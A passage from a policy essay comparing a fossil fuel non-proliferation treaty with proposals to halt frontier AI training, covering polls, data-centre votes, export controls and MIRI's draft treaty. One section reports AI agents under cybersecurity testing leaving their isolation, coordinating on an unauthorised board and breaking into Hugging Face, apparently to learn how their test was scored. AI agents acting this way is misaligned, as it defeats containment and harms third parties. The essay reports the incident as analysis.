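| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% chose standards, 21% the ban |
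| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in support, 25% opposed |

People prefer a ban to no action by a wide margin, but they prefer strict standards to a ban by three to one. The 64% in the first poll includes people who would be satisfied by proof of safety. Only 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The last question combines a pause with a ban, so its results don't show which one people supported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop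 it. Voters seem to want companies to show that more powerful AI is safe before they build it, and many would accept either a halt or tough rules to achieve that.

### Data centres as the local target

In November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the US (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

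This is largely what Green's theory would predict. A data centre is a large building with a known owner, it affects the people nearby, and a town can block it. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Groups linked to the AI industry spent millions on the elections with little success, according to Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

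Few of these voters were asked about frontier training. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Ruddock adds that people in Texas resented a tax break worth a projected $3.3 billion while rural schools were closing. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor there, wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted to restrict "hyperscale" data centres, which limits their size. These restrictions could apply to a large data centre that only runs a hospital's chatbot, but not to one elsewhere that trains models.

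Some of the opposition does concern AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included rules on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to let the data centre go ahead. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI, but it suggests that much of the opposition would not become support for a halt.

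Politicians have tried to join the two causes. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about a dozen states were considering their own construction bans, with little sign that the strictest would pass. By November, voters in Texas, Georgia and Maine had elected governors who favoured a pause. William Lawrence, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause on both data centres and new models.

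A construction ban is a blunt way to halt training. If computing power became scarce, a company could raise prices or limit customers' use and keep training on the chips it had. The policy would then burden the ordinary users it was meant to spare.

So far there is little sign that anger at data centres has put people off using AI. A teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that she regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and wants the government to regulate the companies. But NORC's figures on use stop a year before the ballots, and according to Rutgers University, the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

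### How everyday users pay for training

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Campaigners can reassure these users that they would keep today's models, but subscriptions and business fees help pay for the next training run, and user growth helps persuade investors to pay for the rest.

The fossil fuel divestment campaign targeted shareholders rather than blaming motorists, even though motorists help pay for new oil wells. AI campaigners could likewise ask universities and pension funds not to invest in companies that train frontier models. But the same company usually trains the model and sells access to it, so an investor can't easily support the sale of access without also supporting the training. Asking people to cancel their subscriptions would be more direct, but it would treat ordinary use as part of the wrongdoing. As a compromise, campaigners could recommend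 services that run existing open models and don't train their own frontier models.

Lawrence argues that companies competing for market share will not slow down by themselves, and wants the federal government to step in. A halt that applied to all of them would let each keep its customers without paying for a larger model. This argument is a version of Green and Denniss's idea for splitting the coal industry, and it might make some companies less hostile to a halt.

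### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

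This incident was vivid, but it does not seem to have turned many more people against frontier AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of American adults held that view in February. In late September, 64% of respondents in a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders said AI was developing too fast. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, which could hide a small change but not a large one. Perhaps most people who might have been alarmed by the incident were already worried about AI.

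Politicians moved more, but not immediately. A month after the break-in, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that none of the possible Democratic presidential candidates asked about a pause would answer directly. On 3 September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He was already campaigning for a pause, so it is unclear how much the break-in contributed.

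Because the break-in happened during a developer's own tests, the campaigners can blame the company without blaming people who use chatbots. But the agents were running on models that OpenAI had already trained, so the obvious remedy is to contain them better. California's lawsuit is also about safeguards. An AI accident could easily end as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill did in 2010, when the American government suspended deepwater drilling for some months and then let it resume under stricter safety rules.

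### Scientific and medical benefits

Many people want the benefits that more capable models might bring. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the most popular reasons for developing advanced AI included solving major social and scientific problems. CBS News also found that Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

The coal industry made a similar argument when it presented itself as a friend of the world's poor, who need energy, and Green thought this easy to debunk. The argument is harder to dismiss for AI. Solar panels can generate the same electricity as coal, but if a future model could find a drug that today's models can't, patients without it would have to wait for human researchers or more specialised AI to find the drug, and some would die in the meantime.

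Campaigners answer that a halt need not be permanent and that specialised tools could continue. Miotti argues that there is no technical solution in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people. If so, nobody could count on getting the cures. Lawrence accepts that AI could bring tremendous benefits, but thinks even a 5% chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted bioweapon, is too high.

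This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks the danger is real and fairly close, and it is a better argument against building superintelligence than against training the next ordinary model. MIRI's limit would rule out even new versions of many of today's models, whose risk Hubinger considers low. Campaigners who want a limit that strict would have to ask patients to give up possible treatments for a safety margin, which is much harder to defend than a ban on superintelligence.

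## Finding out who has the power to refuse permission

A campaign against new production needs somebody who can refuse permission for it. For coal, oil and gas, that is usually a government, since a company can't drill or dig without a licence. But in most of the world, a company can train an AI model of any size without permission.

### Who owns what lies underground

In most countries the state owns the oil and gas, whoever owns the land above. Britain's parliament gave the country's petroleum to the Crown in 1934, and Norwegian law gives the state what lies under its seabed. A company that wants to drill there needs permission from the state as owner, so Britain could stop issuing licences for new fields without buying the oil first.

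International law supports this power. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and the International Court of Justice has since recognised the principle as customary law. Newly independent countries wanted this principle to help them take control of resources that foreign companies were extracting. It protects a government's right to sell its oil as much as its right to leave it in the ground, so a fossil fuel treaty depends on each producer's consent.

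The United States is the big exception, because a landowner there often owns the minerals too and can lease them to an oil company without federal permission. The federal government decides on leases only for federal land and waters, which supply roughly a quarter of the country's oil. This is a large gap, because the United States produced 13.6 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, about 40% more than Russia or Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

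American states can still refuse drilling permits on private land, and New York has banned large-scale fracking, but a state that refuses may have to pay the owner. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law against mining coal under people's houses because it took too much from the mining company without compensation. The court upheld a similar law in 1987, so it is hard to predict what a wider ban would cost.

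### When the government owns the oil company

Many governments would have to refuse permission to oil companies they own. Amir Shafaie of the Natural Resource Governance Institute writes in allAfrica's *National Oil Companies Must Lead Global Shift Away From Fossil Fuels* (2026) that national oil companies produced 54% of the world's oil and half of its gas in 2025. They invested about $240 billion that year, more than three times as much as the big private oil companies. In some countries their profits pay for much of the public budget, so a minister who refused permission for a new field would also cut the government's future income.

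State ownership makes a halt easier in one respect, because a government can tell a company it owns to stop. Shafaie thinks some governments also have a selfish reason to do so. NRGI calculated in 2023 that national oil companies planned to spend $1.8 trillion on exploration and production over ten years, and would lose about $425 billion of it if demand fell in line with climate pledges. This won't persuade a finance minister who doesn't expect other countries to keep those pledges. National oil companies were largely missing from the April 2026 conference in Colombia on moving away from fossil fuels, which NRGI's *Santa Marta* calls a significant omission.

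### When a refused company sues

A government that refuses a foreign company permission may end up in investor-state arbitration. More than 2,600 trade and investment agreements allow this, according to *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026), a report by critics of the system. The investor bypasses the national courts and takes its claim to a tribunal, usually of three people. The tribunal decides whether the government broke the agreement and how much it owes, which can include profits the investor never had a chance to earn. There is no ordinary appeal, although a separate committee can annul an award on narrow grounds.

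The British company Rockhopper was hoping for a concession to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field when Italy banned drilling within 12 miles of its coast in 2015. Rockhopper filed a claim in 2017 under the Energy Charter Treaty. Italy had left the treaty by then, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. In August 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay €190 million plus interest. The tribunal found that Italy's failure to grant the concession amounted to unlawful expropriation, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy*.

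A committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed an old criminal conviction, a ground unrelated to the merits of the ban. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper was insured against annulment for €31 million and has filed again. The new tribunal's decision should indicate how far states can restrict extraction on environmental grounds without paying compensation, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*.

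Rockhopper had no licence to produce oil when Italy brought in the ban, but the first tribunal still awarded it money for the licence it had hoped to get. Governments therefore can't assume they will owe nothing if they refuse a new project before anything has been built.

Fossil fuel companies have claimed $443.8 billion in such cases, according to Common Dreams' *As Fossil Fuel ISDS Claims Hit $443 Billion* (2026). Claims are a poor guide to what governments pay. The Australian billionaire Clive Palmer, who had registered his mining company in Singapore, claimed A$300 billion from Australia over an iron ore project. The tribunal decided he wasn't a Singaporean investor and ordered him to pay A$13.6 million in costs, according to AFTINET (2026), an Australian group that campaigns against these tribunals. Palmer is still claiming A$120 billion over coal projects. Perrone and colleagues worry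 more about governments that drop a policy after a threat alone, but this is hard to measure because governments that back down seldom explain why.

### What states control in AI

Private companies own the frontier AI models and own or rent the chips and data centres, and their employees have the know-how. No state owns frontier AI the way Norway owns its oil. Aaron Scher of MIRI points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this also distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons, which belong to governments.

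The EU's AI Act requires notification but not approval. Since 2023 China has controlled the release of many generative AI services by requiring companies to pass a security assessment and register the services before offering them to the public. In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

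States do control several things that a developer needs:

| Control | Who holds it | What a refusal would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | New chip factories | Existing factories and chips |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Supplies for new data centres | Chips already sold |
| Export licences | Mainly the United States | Access for selected foreign companies | American companies at home |
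| Land and power permits | Local and national governments | A new data centre | Training in existing ones |
| Public contracts | Large buyers, above all the US government | One source of income | Training that others pay for |
| Company and security law | The developer's home state | Whatever the legislature chooses | At present, nearly all training |

### Chips and export licences

Few countries can restrict the supply of AI hardware. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment the same year. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has required permits for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC since June 2025. South Korea matters because its companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

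The United States has the widest controls, because it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It has both loosened and tightened its rules during 2026. In January the Commerce Department dropped its default of refusing licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. Officials now decide case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and shipments of each chip to China can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

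On 19 November, the department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies remotely use chips they could not buy (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts American companies there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the control still applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

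A licence that follows the chips and depends on their use is close to what a limit on training would require. But its details suit a different purpose. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the department's measure of processing power, or roughly 760 H100 chips. At the speed MIRI assumes, a Chinese company renting slightly fewer could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about five months. The rule also does not distinguish between training and inference.

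The stated aim of the January rule is to preserve American leadership in AI. The law behind it covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and gives the government no obvious power over an American company that trains a model on its own chips in the United States. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the files that make up advanced models, though the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce that control.

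Enforcement has been incomplete. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would power roughly a million H100s. SemiAnalysis also thinks the November rule could lead Chinese companies to train their models in China and run them abroad, which would put training beyond the reach of American licences.

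### Buildings, contracts and company law

Permits for land and electricity are the most widely shared control, since every data centre needs a site. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their land and power use. The construction ban that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed is still only a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Unlike a drilling licence, which specifies the activity, a data centre permit usually specifies only the site. The planning authority reviews the building before anyone knows what will run in it, and has little say once it is open.

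Public contracts give governments some influence. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of political neutrality. An agency could also refuse to buy from companies that train above a limit, but a company could give up the contract and keep training.

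The attorneys general of Delaware and California used company law to obtain commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, including one that its safety committee could stop the release of a model. They could do this because a charity controlled OpenAI. A 2021 law lets Britain block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, but it covers who owns a company, not what the company trains.

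### The closest thing to a drilling licence

The American export licence is the control already in force that most resembles a drilling licence. An exporter must get permission first, and officials can refuse it, as they do by default for the most powerful chips. It still falls well short of a drilling licence because it restrains foreign rivals but not American companies.

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes closer. Its pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and the department would then run something like a permit system. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their data centres, and that the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the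 technology changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

It is less clear whether the department could refuse a training run once the pause was over. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would submit its plans before development but get final approval before public deployment. Governments grant or refuse a drilling licence at the first stage. If the department could refuse only at the second, the company would already have the model, and somebody could steal it or use it inside the company.

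The bill's prospects are poor for now. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, but Wilkins says it is uncertain whether their moderates will support it, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The main bipartisan alternative would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but would not require them to get permission.

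A legislature that wanted a real equivalent, perhaps because a treaty required one, would have to make training above a set size illegal without a licence. It would also have to let the regulator refuse a licence to a company that had met every safety rule, since otherwise the law would only set standards for training, not limit it. The law would need to require cloud companies to check for a licence before renting out enough chips for such a run. The regulator would also need powers to inspect clusters and lower the threshold, like those in MIRI's draft.

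The legislature would also have to decide who bears the loss when a company has built a data centre for training and can't use it as planned. American courts have tended to protect owners of goods less than owners of land. In 1979 the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of legally acquired eagle feathers without compensating the traders who owned them. A foreign investor in a data centre might still try a claim like Rockhopper's if a treaty covered the investment. Passing the law early would help a government defend against such claims, because investors often argue that they could not have expected the change.

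A state could instead take ownership, which would make its position more like Norway's. The US government owned all the country's material for nuclear weapons and reactors from 1946 until 1964. A 2025 bill in the US Senate would have officials prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. But state ownership would recreate the problem of the national oil company, since the government would profit from the training it was supposed to refuse.

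### Whether chips make AI easier to limit than oil

Many countries produce oil, and no small group of them could cut off the world's supply of drilling equipment for long. But Scher estimates, in what he calls speculation, that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips. Inspectors could in principle count every processor that leaves these factories. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed, they could sharply slow the growth of computing power even in countries that had not accepted a limit.

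This advantage makes AI easier to limit than oil in one important way. But it affects only future supply, and chips already installed could still train new models. The advantage will also shrink if China learns to make comparable chips without foreign machines, which American export controls give it a strong reason to do.

The concentration also means that most governments cannot stop a frontier model from being trained by refusing permission. Any country with oil can keep it in the ground without waiting for the United States. A government that has no frontier developer and no part in making chips can turn down a data centre, but the company can train the same model somewhere else. Even a group of such states could do less to limit AI than a small oil producer can do alone to limit fossil fuels, so which governments join first matters much more for an AI treaty.

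## Turning the three pillars into AI obligations

A government that joined a treaty would promise other governments to use its power to refuse permission. Nobody has yet negotiated such a treaty for fossil fuels. The fullest guide to what it might contain is the 2026 *Treaty Options Papers*, six briefings by Derler and colleagues that set out options from existing treaties without recommending any. For AI, MIRI has already written a complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and notes on the precedents. The drafters accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

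### Promising not to allow new production

Fossil fuel negotiators would first have to settle the treaty's scope. Derler and colleagues ask whether it should cover financing and trade as well as extraction, and whether companies should have duties of their own. They would then choose the form of the promise. An obligation of conduct commits a government to an action, such as refusing licences for new mines, while an obligation of result commits it to an outcome, such as producing a third less oil by 2035.

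A ban on new extraction works well as an obligation of conduct, because anyone can check whether a government has issued a licence. It would also close a gap in the Paris Agreement. Jariwal, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told the International Bar Association that a country can now keep approving new fields and still meet its pledges on paper. A plan on the climate action website of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, proposes a more modest first step, in which coalitions of countries would agree to limit new licences, with incentives for developing countries.

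The options for checking and enforcing these promises are mostly mild. Governments would report on their production and review each other's reports, perhaps with lighter duties for poorer countries. A government that broke its promise might first get help and an action plan, then a formal declaration of non-compliance, and at worst trade sanctions or the suspension of its treaty rights.

The AI counterpart is also an obligation of conduct, since each government would promise not to carry out or permit training above the limit. But training is much easier to hide than an oil field, and the drafters think one successful breach could be fatal. Most of their articles therefore deal with inspection and enforcement.

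### Who would run the AI agreement

Supporters of the fossil fuel treaty hope to get around the big producers. According to e-mc2.gr's *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, experts at a symposium in Bonn said the treaty could sidestep those producers' objections. MIRI's drafters, by contrast, put the big AI producers in charge.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and pay the budget. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules. The Technical Body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could amend the agreement by itself, and the agreement's other members could only make recommendations.

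An alternative version from *If Anyone Builds It* spreads this power more widely. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and decides most matters by majority. Any member state could block an amendment. The two-country version would be quicker to run, but countries such as India and France would have to accept changes they had no vote on.

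### Inspecting chips and people

Once governments had moved their large clusters into monitored facilities, they would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Even a broken chip would count until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

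Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty alongside China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, and the drafters suggest copying that arrangement.

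The IAEA also shows that monitoring on this scale is possible, since it watches more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras. But although a camera can show that stored uranium is still there, it can't show what a chip is computing. The drafters would also allow less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, which are probably the sites a rival would most want to see.

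The limits on research require governments to keep track of people. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters believe that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences. To encourage insiders to report violations, member countries would offer them asylum and prevent confidentiality agreements from being used to silence them.

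If a member suspected a hidden data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. The version from If Anyone Builds It requires a simple majority in favour. MIRI's drafters rely instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would check compliance separately and receive all the technical body's information. That might satisfy the two governments, but it gives other members little assurance.

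### Outsiders, cheats and leavers

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, although members could end that access too. The drafters see access to chips as a reason to join.

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging, seizing or bombing a data centre, whether or not the host country had joined. The attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

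This goes far beyond trade sanctions, which are among the harshest of the fossil fuel options, and its legal basis is questionable. A treaty can't remove the rights of a country that hasn't joined it. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. The drafters argue that countries may have to act early in self-defence because of the speed and scale of the threat. They made the article explicit because they think a clear warning deters better than a vague one.

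The rules on leaving are also strict. A country can leave the NPT with three months' notice and keep its reactors. Under the AI draft, a country would have to give a year's notice and spend that year handing over or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, and the drafters concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

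They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Such measures are less necessary for the fossil fuel treaty, because a country that left it would usually need years to bring a new field into production.

### Objections to the draft

MIRI expects readers to object, among other objections, that governments lack the political will, and replies that they could start small. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, later notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. This reply explains how governments could begin but gives them no reason to go on to negotiate limits.

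A second group of objections concerns the length of the halt, which could be decades. The drafters would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They admit that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but say nobody can be confident it would be enough. Some AI companies hope AI will do much of the alignment research, which would make a short pause sufficient. The drafters reply that early systems may be too weak to do this research and stronger ones too dangerous to build. This is a good reason not to count on the companies' plan, but the two approaches are partly compatible, since researchers could still use existing models for alignment work during a halt.

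Critics might also fear a system that tracks researchers and gives two governments control over the world's computing power. The drafters accept that governments could abuse it, but say superintelligence would be worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That could happen only if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed them, which the drafters consider unlikely on the current path. Their stronger argument is therefore that the alternative to some loss of freedom may be extinction.

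Practical enforcement is harder to defend. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping people from acquiring chips outside the system, finding chips already outside it, and preventing chips inside it from escaping control. It proposes finding each policy's "enforcement breaking point", the level of compute at which the policy stops working. MIRI's own estimates suggest that the breaking point for finding clusters may already be too high, because the draft covers clusters that inspectors might struggle to find. The drafters rely on the research limits to keep a forbidden run on so few chips impractically slow.

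### Whether AI needs a phase-out

Under the second pillar, a fossil fuel treaty could require countries to cut production by a fixed quantity or a percentage, or let each country choose its own cut. Some duty to cut is necessary because existing fields keep adding to the harm. It is much less obvious that an AI treaty needs a similar duty, since most supporters of a halt accept today's models. MIRI's draft does not include a phase-out.

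Governments could still agree to retire the most dangerous models. If tests showed that a model could help people make a biological weapon, its developer would have to delete it. This might work for a model that exists only on a company's servers, but not for one that the public has already downloaded. Even when a model hasn't been released, deletion is hard to prove because a copy can fit on a portable hard drive. DeepSeek's R1, for example, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes.

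Inspectors would therefore have to look for the model in use. *The Closing Window* gives weapons development and AI research as examples of work inspectors might try to detect. MIRI's drafters think detecting a model's use would be much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

Another option is to shrink the clusters. If a fifth of all AI chips wore out each year and factories replaced only half of those, the stock would fall by 10% a year and halve in less than seven years. A country that broke the agreement would have fewer chips for a forbidden run, which would give others more time to react. But ordinary users would also have less computing power. Engineers might offset this by finding ways to run models more efficiently, though the draft might restrict some of that research.

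Doing nothing about existing models is the easiest choice to explain to users, and it makes sense as long as the danger comes mainly from future models. Its main drawback is unfairness, because the owners of the largest models, who are mostly American and Chinese, could keep them while a country without one could not train its own.

### Who would lose, and what others could offer them

The third pillar of the fossil fuel treaty is partly a way to win support for the first two. Some developing countries get more than half of their national budget from fossil fuel production, and a few get more than 80%, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The briefing suggests a global fund, technology transfers and more time for countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels. Rich Gulf states might need time and technology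 more than money.

An AI halt would hurt a different and generally richer group of people than a fossil fuel phase-out would. Investors have paid for data centres and research expecting better models, and the drafters admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. American law would require the government to pay for any chips it seized. Compensating investors for lost profits on models that nobody had trained would be much harder to justify, although some of the losses would fall on ordinary people's pensions.

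Chip exporters such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose growth but keep some business, because the draft allows factories to make replacements for old chips. Importers could help by guaranteeing to buy a minimum number of chips each year. Regions with data centres would keep their existing sites, which could run today's models, but might lose the construction work and taxes they expected from new sites. Retraining and regional aid would suit these regions much as they suit coal towns.

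Like the miners, AI researchers would lose their work under the treaty. The drafters point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. The center was partly a safety measure, because unemployed weapons scientists might sell what they knew. Governments would have the same reason to find AI researchers other work, such as medical AI or alignment, though they might struggle to match the salaries.

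Countries hoping to catch up would have the strongest complaint, because they would give up the chance to build a frontier model while the leaders kept theirs. The natural offer to them is shared access to existing models. The drafters suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without a full programme of their own, but they give few details.

Countries could get access in two ways, each with a serious drawback. A country with its own copy of the model could run it independently, but the model might leak and nobody could take it back. If a country used the model over the internet instead, the owner could cut off its access in a dispute. An agreement could guarantee service at a fixed price and have a neutral body hold a copy, but a country with reason to distrust Washington and Beijing might still prefer to train its own model.

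The fossil fuel campaign's proposals for debt relief would be of limited use for AI. An indebted country may drill for oil because it needs foreign currency to pay its creditors, so cancelling the debt removes one reason to drill. The main AI producers are the United States and China, and neither trains models to pay off foreign debt. Debt relief might persuade a poorer country to join, but it would be a payment for joining rather than compensation for a loss caused by the halt.

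The idea of a club of buyers and sellers transfers better to AI. In its introduction to the options papers, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative says a treaty would build trade relationships that attract both producers and consumers. For example, importers could promise to buy their shrinking supplies from members that are winding down production. The Initiative also wants arrangements to stabilise prices, because sudden swings make an orderly phase-out harder to plan. Van Asselt and Newell's *Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground* treats a club as one of two possible routes, the other being a broader environmental treaty.

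MIRI's draft already works like such a club. Members could normally trade AI chips with each other, while outsiders could not buy them. This would give outsiders a strong incentive to join as long as members controlled the supply of advanced chips. An oil club would have less power over outsiders, who could usually find another seller.

The table compares the main duties under each pillar.

| Pillar | Fossil fuel duty | AI duty | Weakest point for AI |
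|---|---|---|---|
| No new extraction | Refuse permission for new mines and fields | Prohibit training above a limit and open chips to inspection | Small or secret clusters, and vetoes over inspections |
| Phase-out | Cut existing production | None in MIRI's draft; possibly retire dangerous models or shrink clusters | Hidden copies of retired models |
| Just transition | Provide finance, debt relief, technology and support for workers | Share existing models and find researchers other work | Dependence on owners who can cut off access |

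## Measuring planned growth against a limit

Governments that promise to limit production need to know how far their current plans exceed the limit. For fossil fuels, the best-known measure is the production gap, which is the difference between the coal, oil and gas that governments plan to produce and the amount consistent with a climate limit. Nobody seems to publish a comparable figure for AI.

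### How the Production Gap Report works

Research institutes have published the Production Gap Report five times since 2019. The latest edition covers government plans as of August 2025 and uses the same method as the 2023 edition, according to *About This Report* (SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD, 2025). There seems to be no 2026 edition. On 22 November 2026, the Treaty Initiative was still citing the finding that governments plan to produce "more than double" the amount of fossil fuels consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C (*COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*).

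SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD and UNEP's *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report* (2023) explains the method:

1. The researchers collect governments' plans and forecasts. In 2023 they found figures for 19 countries, which produced about 80% of the world's fossil fuels.
2. They convert the figures to exajoules, a unit of energy. For example, a million barrels of Australian oil a day comes to 1.9 exajoules a year.
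3. If a country's figures stop before 2050, they usually extend them with trends from an IEA scenario of governments' stated policies.
4. They scale the totals up to the whole world. The IEA scenario has the 17 countries with oil figures producing 76% of the world's oil in 2030, so dividing their total by 0.76 gives a world figure.
5. They compare the result with pathways that climate modellers prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. The 1.5°C pathways have a better than even chance of ending the century below 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot on the way. The 2°C pathways have a better than two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C throughout.

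The gap is then a simple ratio:

gap = (planned production ÷ consistent production) − 1

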